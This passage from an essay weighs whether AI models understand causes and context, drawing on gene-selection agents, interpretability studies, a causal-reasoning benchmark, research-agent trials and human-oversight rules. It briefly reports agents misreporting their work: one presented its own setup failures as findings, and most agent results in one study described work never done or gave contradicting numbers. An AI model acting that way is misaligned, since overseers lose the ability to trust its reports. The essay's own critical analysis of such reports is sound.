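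Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, ran a similar test on images of cells. Each agent picked 1,000 of about 8,000 genes over ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 29.3 relevant genes when given true results, 18.4 when given shuffled results and 20.4 when given none. Random selection yielded 11.0. The slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from true results, partly because about 45% of the genes it proposed weren't on the list it had to choose from.

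The newer model was clearly using the results, but the software helped by listing the most common opening letters in the names of successful genes, and related genes often have similar names. In *CADS* (2026), a search program with no language model made 2.6 confirmed discoveries per run with true results and none with shuffled ones. The shuffling test can therefore show that a whole system learns from feedback without showing that the language model in it does.

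How much the results help also varies. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 20 gene-switching experiments more recent than those in their training set. Gemini 3.1 Pro found relevant genes at 4.71 times the rate of random choice when it saw its results, and 4.38 times the rate when it didn't. It learned something from the results, but most of its success came from what it already knew.

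Still, current models can be quite sensitive to evidence. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) swapped the recorded scores of different strategies, and GPT-6 Astra changed its choices. Reordering the records did not have this effect. In a task about planning experiments, false scores also led to worse final results, even though the agent could take new measurements.

### Causes in real laboratories

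The gene experiments are a modest case of an AI system proposing real causes that laboratory results support. If a cell looks different after scientists switch off a gene, the gene affects the cell's appearance. But scientists had done this laboratory work before the agent made its choices. People also chose the genes to test, the features to measure and the threshold for a relevant result.

In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that switching off genes with different functions, including DNA repair and the control of cell division, changed the texture of the cell nucleus in the same way. To explain this, it proposed that switching off any of these genes stopped cells from dividing. Wainrib and colleagues call this explanation correct, but they relied on existing data rather than a new experiment designed to test it.

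*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) includes a computational biologist's account of working with such a system on existing genetic data. The biologist compared it to supervising a new graduate student. The system carried out well-defined analyses competently but needed guidance on general direction and occasional correction of its assumptions. In one round, it treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, such as "CD", which undermined that round's conclusion. Separate auditing agents helped expose the mistake.

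Other systems work with a physical laboratory. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes GALILEO, which searches for peptides (short chains of amino acids) that could serve as medicines. It starts from a collection of peptides informed by clinical knowledge and makes small changes to them. Robots make and test the new versions. GALILEO uses the results to choose what to try next and to revise its hypotheses about how the peptides work. A peptide that works doesn't by itself confirm such a hypothesis, because several mechanisms might produce the same benefit. Telling them apart would require an experiment for which the hypotheses predict different results.

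## What do the internal workings of models show about understanding?

Two systems can give the same answers and work in completely different ways, as Block's lookup machine and a human speaker would. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly. Researchers then found that it was responding to a watermark on every horse picture in its training data. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the problem didn't show in its scores.

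Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal workings of neural networks. They have an advantage over people who study brains, because they can record every number in a network as it runs, change any of those numbers, and run the network again.

Some critics commit the redescription fallacy from the first section when they argue that there is no need to look inside a language model because it only predicts words. Millière and Buckner had defined the fallacy more broadly in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), as any argument that a system can't have an ability because its workings can be described in simpler terms, such as statistics or linear algebra. By that reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is only neurons firing. Rejecting the argument doesn't show that any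 model reasons or understands.

### Information that is there and information that is used

When a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find out what information these contain, researchers often train a probe, a small separate program that predicts one fact from the activations. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", not "is", because the subject is "keys". If a probe can predict from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural, the activations contain that information.

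A model might not use the information its internal states contain. The wear on a car's tyres contains information about how far the car has travelled, but the odometer doesn't depend on it. Millière and Buckner therefore say that an internal state represents something only if it also guides what the system does. To test this, researchers have erased the information about singular and plural from language models, leaving everything else as it was, and found that verb agreement got worse.

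Mistakes provide a further check. Suppose the model writes "is" after a plural subject, and the probe shows that the model represents the subject as singular. If changing that state to plural makes the model write "are", then the wrong state probably caused the wrong verb.

These experiments are interventions in Pearl's sense, but on the network instead of the world. They can show what causes a model's answers, which is a separate question from whether the model represents causes.

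### Concepts and facts

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects:

1. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing.
2. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts in ways that happen to be true, and can keep track of changes.
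3. Principled understanding connects many facts through one underlying rule.

Their example of the first tier is a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Concepts are hard to find because a model seems to represent far more of them than a layer has activations (the numbers it computes), so each activation helps represent many concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to rewrite one layer's activations as a combination of a few items, which they call features, from a long list. Their longest list had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active for any one token. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the second network had been trained only on text.

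Researchers can also turn a feature up, which they call steering. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude's replies focus on the bridge. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature does much of what a concept does, because it brings together many descriptions of one thing and affects what the model writes.

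This may overstate how neatly the feature matches the bridge. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own scoring, the typical text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Only very strong activation reliably indicates the bridge. The post compares the feature's name to calling water "the drowning liquid". Steering at ten times the normal maximum has a similar weakness, because it shows what the feature does under conditions that never occur in ordinary use. Turning the feature off and asking questions about the bridge would show more about its usual role.

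The second tier includes facts, such as where a landmark is. Budding uses the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge to ask whether a language model can know such facts tacitly. A system with explicit knowledge looks up a stored statement. A system that merely conforms to a rule behaves as the rule requires, whatever the cause. A system with tacit knowledge is in between, with no stored statement but a single internal cause for all its answers that depend on the fact.

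An intervention can distinguish this from memorisation. If a network has memorised a separate answer to each question about the Eiffel Tower, changing one answer leaves the others unchanged, but if the answers have a common cause, changing that cause should change them all. Kevin Meng and co-authors tested this on GPT-J, an early language model, by editing weights that seemed to store particular facts. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model generated text in which people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Edits usually carried over to rephrased questions and left most unrelated facts unchanged.

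Davies himself thought that neural networks couldn't have tacit knowledge, because a word like "coffee" produces different activations in different sentences, so no identical activation recurs to trigger the common cause. Budding replies that similar activations are enough. That seems reasonable, because the edits carried over to new wordings. But Budding calls the evidence preliminary, partly because another group found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well. Meng and co-authors may therefore have found a place where they could change the fact without finding where the model stored it.

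### A game board

Facts can also change while a model is working. Othello-GPT is a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves. It did so even in games that began with an opening left out of its training data. Those games made up about a quarter of all possible games.

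Kenneth Li and co-authors trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Simple probes did badly. More flexible ones were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, but a flexible probe might be computing much of the board state itself. Neel Nanda and co-authors then trained simple probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white", and these read the board almost perfectly. When either group changed the model's internal state for a square, for example by flipping a disc, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

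Othello-GPT contains a representation of the board and uses it, but not for everything. Millière and Buckner report that the model seems to rely on a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict, and that there is no evidence it uses this representation to play out future moves. Nanda and co-authors found that the model depended less on the representation near the end of a game.

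In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such networks use the board when they learn something new. They trained a network on 20 million Othello games, then on small sets of examples in which each board position had a random label, 0 or 1. Different games can lead to the same position, and a network that relied on positions would give those games the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.70, while a network with no Othello training scored 0.71.

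Vafa and colleagues think their networks mainly learned to distinguish positions with different legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. This makes sense because training for legal moves doesn't reward a network for representing anything else about the board.

### Addition on a clock

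For the third tier, Beckmann and Queloz use a small network that Nanda and co-authors trained to add numbers on a loop, as we do with hours. On a clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. The network's loop had 113 numbers instead of 12, so 55 + 71 = 126 became 13.

The network soon memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new examples jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden improvement grokking. The improvement happened only when training also penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions.

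The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Adding them gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. The network doesn't add angles directly. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which for 9 are 0 and −1, and for 5 are about −0.87 and 0.5. It then combines them using the standard formulas:

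- cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°. Adding a full turn doesn't change an angle's cosine or sine, so the network needs no separate step to start again after 12.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, so a small error could give a wrong answer the highest score. The network solves this by repeating the calculation on several circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds. The table shows how this would work for 9 + 5 with three circles.

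| Candidate | Normal speed | Double speed | Triple speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.37 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The faster circles separate 2 from 3 more clearly, but each also gives some wrong answers the highest possible score. Only the right answer scores high on all three circles. The actual network used five.

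Nanda and co-authors checked this explanation by switching off parts of the network at different stages of training. This let them measure separately how well the circuit for adding angles and the memorised answers worked. The circuit had formed gradually, before accuracy on new examples rose sharply. That rise came while the penalty on large weights was removing the memorised answers.

This is a clear case of understanding as compression, since a compact method replaced a long list of sums. Beckmann and Queloz say it meets most of the conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. That is generous, because a person who understands clock arithmetic can say what would happen on a clock with ten hours, whereas this network's general method works only on its own loop of 113. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the circuit is "crystallized" understanding, fixed when training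 ends, and that finding a new rule while solving a problem is a further ability.

### Planets without gravity

A network can predict something well without learning the principle behind it. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million weights on the simulated positions of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in systems that weren't in its training data.

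Kepler could also predict where planets would go, because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like this by training it further to predict the force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. They then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found a different formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they used a comparison system that received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the search found Newton's law in every sample.

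The comparison is a little unfair because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the network could hardly have inferred the mass from the positions. It could have inferred the distance, though, and three of the five formulas omit the distance.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more alike to the network than distant ones. The network learned only roughly which bins were close together, and it couldn't calculate distances without knowing this accurately.

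Liu and colleagues gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, in simpler simulations where every sun had the same mass. They also added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. A network that could use the last 100 positions learned something like Kepler's model. Simple probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. When a network could use only the last two positions, probes could recover the force almost perfectly, but the dimensions of the ellipse less accurately.

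There is a simple reason why two positions favour the force. If the time step is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A network that predicts accurately from only two positions will probably calculate something close to that pull. Liu and colleagues therefore obtained Newton's model by restricting the network's input, which is less impressive than a network finding it unaided. They also used only probes, which show that the network contains information about the force but not that it uses that information. To show that it does, someone would have to alter the network's internal representation of the force and find that its predictions change to match.

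The network that fitted ellipses made the better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so the model that explains the orbits had no advantage on this task. That model would help if conditions changed, though. If a sun suddenly lost half its mass, anyone using Newton's law could halve the force and keep predicting the orbit, while the old ellipse would be useless. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network with Newton's model would do better on unfamiliar cases, but they didn't test this.

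The orbit studies come closer to the question of causes than the work on bridges and boards, because a force explains why a planet moves as it does. Beckmann and Queloz also mention that Anthropic researchers have traced circuits for medical diagnosis in Claude models. But a circuit could lead from "fever" to "malaria" without representing which causes which. For a more direct test, researchers could tell a language model the firing squad story and then alter its internal representation of the captain's signal. If the model used the causal graph, its answers about the riflemen and the prisoner should change, but its answer about the court's order shouldn't. If it had only learned that these events go together, its answer about the court might change too.

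### Correct definitions, wrong examples

In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and co-authors described a failure they called Potemkin understanding, in which a model defines a concept correctly but misapplies it. The name refers to the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The models they tested usually got definitions right but often failed to recognise or produce examples.

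They argue that this undermines the use of human exams to test models. A few questions can be enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in fairly predictable ways, and someone who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one. If models go wrong in ways that people don't, a good answer to the same question is weaker evidence of understanding. Hills would probably say that a model like this lacks the abilities that make up understanding, at least for that concept. GPT-4o is now outdated. These were also tests of behaviour, so they don't show what went wrong inside the model. Separate mechanisms may have produced the definition and the poem.

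### A patchwork of mechanisms

Models often use several mechanisms at once. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 using one mechanism that estimates the answer at around 92, another that computes its last digit, 5, and a third that computes its last two digits, 95. Together they produce 95. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it uses one pathway that makes all sports more likely answers and another that leads from his name to basketball.

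The mechanisms also vary in quality. Beckmann and Queloz describe a study in which researchers removed the weights that mattered only for particular inputs. The model became worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a text in its prompt. This suggests that memorised material and general skills are partly separate within a model.

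Researchers found a circuit in language models that handles the logical form of an argument regardless of its subject. But other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements are can override it. The models were less willing to accept "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an argument that all apples are fruits because they are edible fruits, although both arguments are valid (assuming there are apples).

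Beckmann and Queloz think this is a real difference between models and people. They accept that people also use shortcuts, but say people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many things. They say a model doesn't deserve the trust we give to a mind that works this way, because the model's good mechanisms compete with so many poor ones.

That describes scientists at their best, and most human thinking is less orderly. Millière and Buckner point out that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and that language models make the same kind of mistake. The New York University students saw connections between causes that the questions described as independent. An electrician looking for a fault may combine a theory of circuits, a memory of a similar house and a habit of checking the kitchen first, and we would still say that she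 understands wiring. She can notice when the habit conflicts with the theory and follow the theory. Beckmann and Queloz mention that language models have some features that track the model's confidence, but describe these as scattered checks without central control.

A patchwork of mechanisms can therefore count as understanding on most of the philosophers' accounts, provided that the better mechanisms determine the answer. Grimm and Hills would look at whether the system handles new cases and what-if questions, however many mechanisms it uses. Wilkenfeld would want at least one of them to be compact. But whether a model understands may then vary from one question to the next. Someone who tested it only on arguments with believable conclusions would see correct answers but couldn't tell whether it was relying on logic or plausibility.

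## Do models grasp the context in which their answers are used?

An answer can be right about causes and still be wrong for the person who asked. Critics often attribute this to a lack of context, which can mean any of four things. A medical case can illustrate all four. It is adapted from *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of causal reasoning about written passages.

A 58-year-old man has a heart attack because a clot has blocked an artery that supplies his heart. The standard treatment is PCI, in which doctors reopen the artery with a small balloon on the end of a thin tube. If the man can't reach a hospital that does this within about two hours, doctors generally give him a clot-dissolving drug instead. His own doctor asks a language model what to do. Context could then mean:

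- **The surrounding text.** If the notes mention two patients, the model has to work out which of them "he" is.
- **The facts of the case.** The nearest hospital that does PCI is four hours away.
- **The purpose and the stakes.** The doctor has to act now. A student revising for an exam might ask the same question, and for the student "PCI" could be a perfectly good answer.
- **Local knowledge that nobody writes down.** The staff all know that the ambulance takes an extra hour when the river is high.

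*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) draws a related distinction between general causal claims, such as that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and claims about particular cases, such as that smoking caused a certain patient's cancer. A model could know all the general claims without knowing anything about the patient.

Local knowledge is easy to overlook. In *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, Rettberg (2024) describes searching in Norwegian for how to install a dryer in Bergen. Most of the results were written for gas dryers, although Norwegian dryers don't run on gas, and Rettberg concluded that the pages were machine translations of foreign ones. Rettberg was using a search engine, but a language model trained mainly on American text could make the same mistake in fluent Norwegian.

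### Missing facts and unused facts

Suppose the model recommends PCI for the man with the heart attack. If the doctor didn't mention the four-hour journey, the model lacked a fact it needed, and a cardiologist who got the same message might have given the same bad advice. If the doctor did mention it, the model failed to use it. Supplying more information helps only in the first case.

A tester can find out which fault a model has by changing the message and comparing the answers. Adding the journey time should change the recommendation to the drug. Adding that the man recently had a brain haemorrhage should rule the drug out, because the drug could cause another. An irrelevant addition, such as the colour of his car, should change nothing, because a model that revised its advice whenever someone added a sentence would be no better than one that never revised it.

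An experienced colleague who didn't know the distance would ask about it before answering. A model that answers without asking lacks that fact and has also failed to recognize that its answer depends on it. But a request for more information isn't always a good sign. Zhao and colleagues report that models in the Qwen family often respond that they have too little information to identify a cause when the evidence is in the text.

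### Which facts matter?

To ask the right question, a system has to pick out the journey time from countless facts that make no difference. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered a narrow version of this problem in 1969, when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. They had to state what each action changes and everything it leaves unchanged. For example, painting a block changes its colour but not its position. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that could take almost 100,000 statements. They called this the frame problem. Causal graphs offer one way to avoid it, because changing one equation in the firing-squad model leaves the others as they were.

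Philosophers also use the name "frame problem" for the broader problem of how a system can tell what is relevant without considering everything. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. A second robot works out the consequences of its actions first, but the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still listing the irrelevant ones when its time runs out. A causal graph doesn't help, because somebody has to decide which variables to put in it.

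Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, thought that people avoid the problem because they don't start with a set of neutral facts. An experienced driver slows down for a bend without calculating anything, and people in a lift stand a comfortable distance apart without knowing any rule about it. Dreyfus called this skilled coping. He argued that programmers could never replace it with facts and rules, because a program would need further rules for when to apply each rule, and still more rules for applying those, without end.

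Dreyfus's objection to rules was a good argument against the AI of the 1960s and 1970s, but nobody gives a language model a list of rules about relevance. If someone asks about treating a heart attack, current models tend to mention delays and bleeding risks and leave out irrelevant details. Dreyfus accepted that neural networks escape this objection, but he doubted that a network would generalise from its experience as people do unless it had a body, needs and upbringing like ours. If he was right, models should do well in familiar situations but misjudge what matters in unusual ones.

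In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is what computers do well, and it covers calculation and pattern recognition. Judgment, in his sense, also requires a commitment to getting the world right. Someone with judgment knows that their picture of a situation is only a picture, and gives it up if it doesn't fit the world. Smith thought this requires caring about what happens, and that existing machines don't care.

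It is hard to test whether a machine cares, but easier to test whether it treats an odd result as a sign of its own mistake, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. But in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got a result that seemed to overturn its main finding, checked the statistics and found an error.

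### Three questions about one passage

Many tests of causal reasoning use a different story for each question, so a low score on counterfactuals might only mean that those stories were harder. METER instead asks three questions about each of its 4,145 passages. For a passage about a man who had a heart attack, it asks what caused the poor blood supply to his heart, what would happen if doctors performed PCI, and whether less of the heart muscle would have died if they had found the blockage at the first screening.

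Li and colleagues also tried to prevent models from answering from memory. They showed each pair of events to three models without the passage, and kept the pair only if all three answered that one did not cause the other. Every question has five options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| | Causes in the text | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
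|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

All these models are now outdated, and the human comparison group was five students who answered a sample of 100 questions. Still, the models were nearly as good as the students at finding causes in a text, but much worse at counterfactuals.

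Each wrong option has one of four faults, so the choices show how a model went wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that irrelevant facts distract models when they look for causes in the text, and that models depart from the passage when they answer the harder questions. They give each fault as a share of a model's mistakes. As a percentage of all questions, Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes come to roughly this:

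| Fault in the chosen option | Causes in the text | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant | 3.8 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| No support in the passage | 1.5 | 6.4 | 11.5 |
| Contradicts the passage or question | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Reverses cause and effect | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Irrelevant facts misled the model most often on counterfactuals. They made up a smaller share of its mistakes there only because unsupported and contradictory answers increased by a larger proportion.

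Since the passage was in the prompt, these look like failures to use information. An experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small model, supports this. Li and colleagues blocked the direct flow of information from the relevant sentences to the answer options in the network's first 24 layers, though information could still have reached the options indirectly, through the question. Accuracy fell from 83% to 58% on causes in the text but hardly changed on the other questions, where the model was apparently already making little use of those sentences. Repeating the relevant sentences in the prompt raised the scores of three small models by at most 2.6 percentage points, so finding the right sentences wasn't their main difficulty.

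Some of METER's official answers are doubtful, though. One passage suggests that Aimery of Cyprus took the title of king in April or May 1196, "because" the Pope called him king in a letter that December. Here "because" introduces a historian's evidence, but METER treats the letter as the cause of something that happened seven months earlier. It marks as wrong the option that Aimery's new title led the Pope to call him king. The check against memory may have favoured errors like this. A sensible model would answer that a December letter did not cause a decision in the spring, and that answer would keep the pair in the test.

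The same passage describes new Catholic bishops who had taken over the income of the Greek Orthodox bishops. METER asks what would happen if the Pope made them share it. The official answer is that the Catholic bishops would use the payments to pressure the Orthodox bishops into accepting their authority. That is a guess, so some of the models' "unsupported" answers may have been about as reasonable as the official ones. The students' high scores suggest that most of the questions are better than this, or at least that the students and the test's editors found the same guesses plausible.

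METER is also a limited guide to use in practice because most of its passages come from Wikipedia and news reports, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Medical records can mislead in ways that a short passage doesn't. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes an older program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors often do so because they suspect sepsis, so a warning that relies on this input comes too late to be much use.

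### When nobody has defined success

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. The distinction matters here because whoever writes a verifiable task builds a definition of success into the check, while in an open-ended task the worker has to judge from the purpose what would be good enough.

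Their main evidence is a study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three co-wrote. The researchers gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for the language model on each. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, although most of the co-authors surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the agents' papers were poor. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

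The agents had much of the information they needed to do better. Their instructions set a limit of nine pages, but both papers ran onto a tenth. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviews raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, along with minor ones. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. This resembles the broader frame problem, since the agents received the important criticisms but didn't treat them as more important than the rest.

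Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults, but both companies have since released stronger models. Results from this autumn mostly point the same way:

- The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong and colleagues report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for human staff on average, and that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the newer models still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.
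- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write follow-ups to papers by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 results met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

Other results don't fit the distinction neatly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method and measured how much it improved a model. Success was easy to check, yet the best attempts achieved only 15% of the gain from a human-devised method. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of one group of complex coding tasks, even though code is usually easier to check than research.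 So novelty and complexity seem to matter as well as whether anyone can check the result.

Open-ended work also provides favourable evidence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make for his readers. He judged the resulting video to be at the level of a human expert, and says the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors. This is one user's opinion of one result, but he gave almost no further guidance, leaving the model to decide nearly everything about purpose and audience. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

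Some of the remaining gap may come from missing information. Epoch's staff know things about their readers that no prompt includes, and the researchers who graded the two AI papers had spent months on the same questions. A new employee without that background would struggle too. But when Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the house style and asked it to design a graphic, the model still included far too much, whereas an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart.

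## Does a lack of understanding show that people must check AI outputs?

Many people who say that AI doesn't understand causes or context conclude that a person has to check what it produces. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. The model lacks causal or contextual understanding.
2. Without it, the model makes mistakes in unfamiliar cases and can't tell that it has made them.
3. A person has the understanding that the model lacks.
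4. So a person must review the model's output.

How well people check AI outputs is a separate question. But even if every reviewer had perfect understanding, the rest of the argument would need some correction.

### Who uses the argument

The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, tells them to verify everything that language models produce. Its guidance, *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence software* (2024, last reviewed in November 2025), says the models "don't understand concepts, emotions or causality in the way humans do" and compares them to the predictive text on a phone.

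The UK Government (2025) told civil servants in its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* that AI systems "currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness", and that people must validate any high-risk decision that AI influences. The playbook lists these as separate principles. UKAuthority's *Civil servants told to use generative AI with caution* reports that earlier Cabinet Office advice connected them, telling users to treat the tools' results with caution because the tools can't understand context, which could distort the results.

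The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* reports that courts in the Australian state of Victoria don't use AI to decide cases or prepare reasons, because AI "does not engage in a reasoning process" or a process specific to the case. Many respondents quoted in IOP Publishing's *AI and peer review 2025* thought language models shouldn't write whole peer reviews because the models aren't experts and can't do higher-level reasoning.

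Other bodies call for much the same checks without mentioning understanding. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) tells doctors to check, as far as is reasonably practicable, that an AI output is accurate and suits the individual patient. Its reasons are that AI can make mistakes, reflect bias or invent information, and that doctors remain responsible for their decisions. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, from a committee of medical journal editors, asks for checks because the output can be "incorrect, incomplete, or biased". A short version of the UK Government's principles says only that outputs aren't always accurate and leaves out the remark about reasoning, perhaps to save space.

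This is the safer way to argue. The Bar Council's evidence has little to do with causes. It cites a New York lawyer who submitted six fictitious cases that ChatGPT had suggested, and a 2024 study in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. These errors would justify checking even if the tools understood causes perfectly. A barrister can expose a fictitious case by looking it up in a database, which requires no understanding of the law, but someone has to understand the law to judge whether a real case supports the point in dispute. The Bar Council requires both checks.

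### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for uses listed in an annex, such as recruitment. As the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

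- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, known as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 requires understanding only from the overseer and doesn't address whether AI understands anything. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and the measures must be in proportion to the risk. A system that understood causes very well could still be dangerous if someone misused it, so the article would apply to it too.

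Nor does it generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities where two checks would be disproportionate. One person would be enough to supply the understanding a machine lacks, so requiring two implies that there is another reason for the review.

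These rules will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A 2026 amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by the time of the update.

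### Which kind of understanding is missing?

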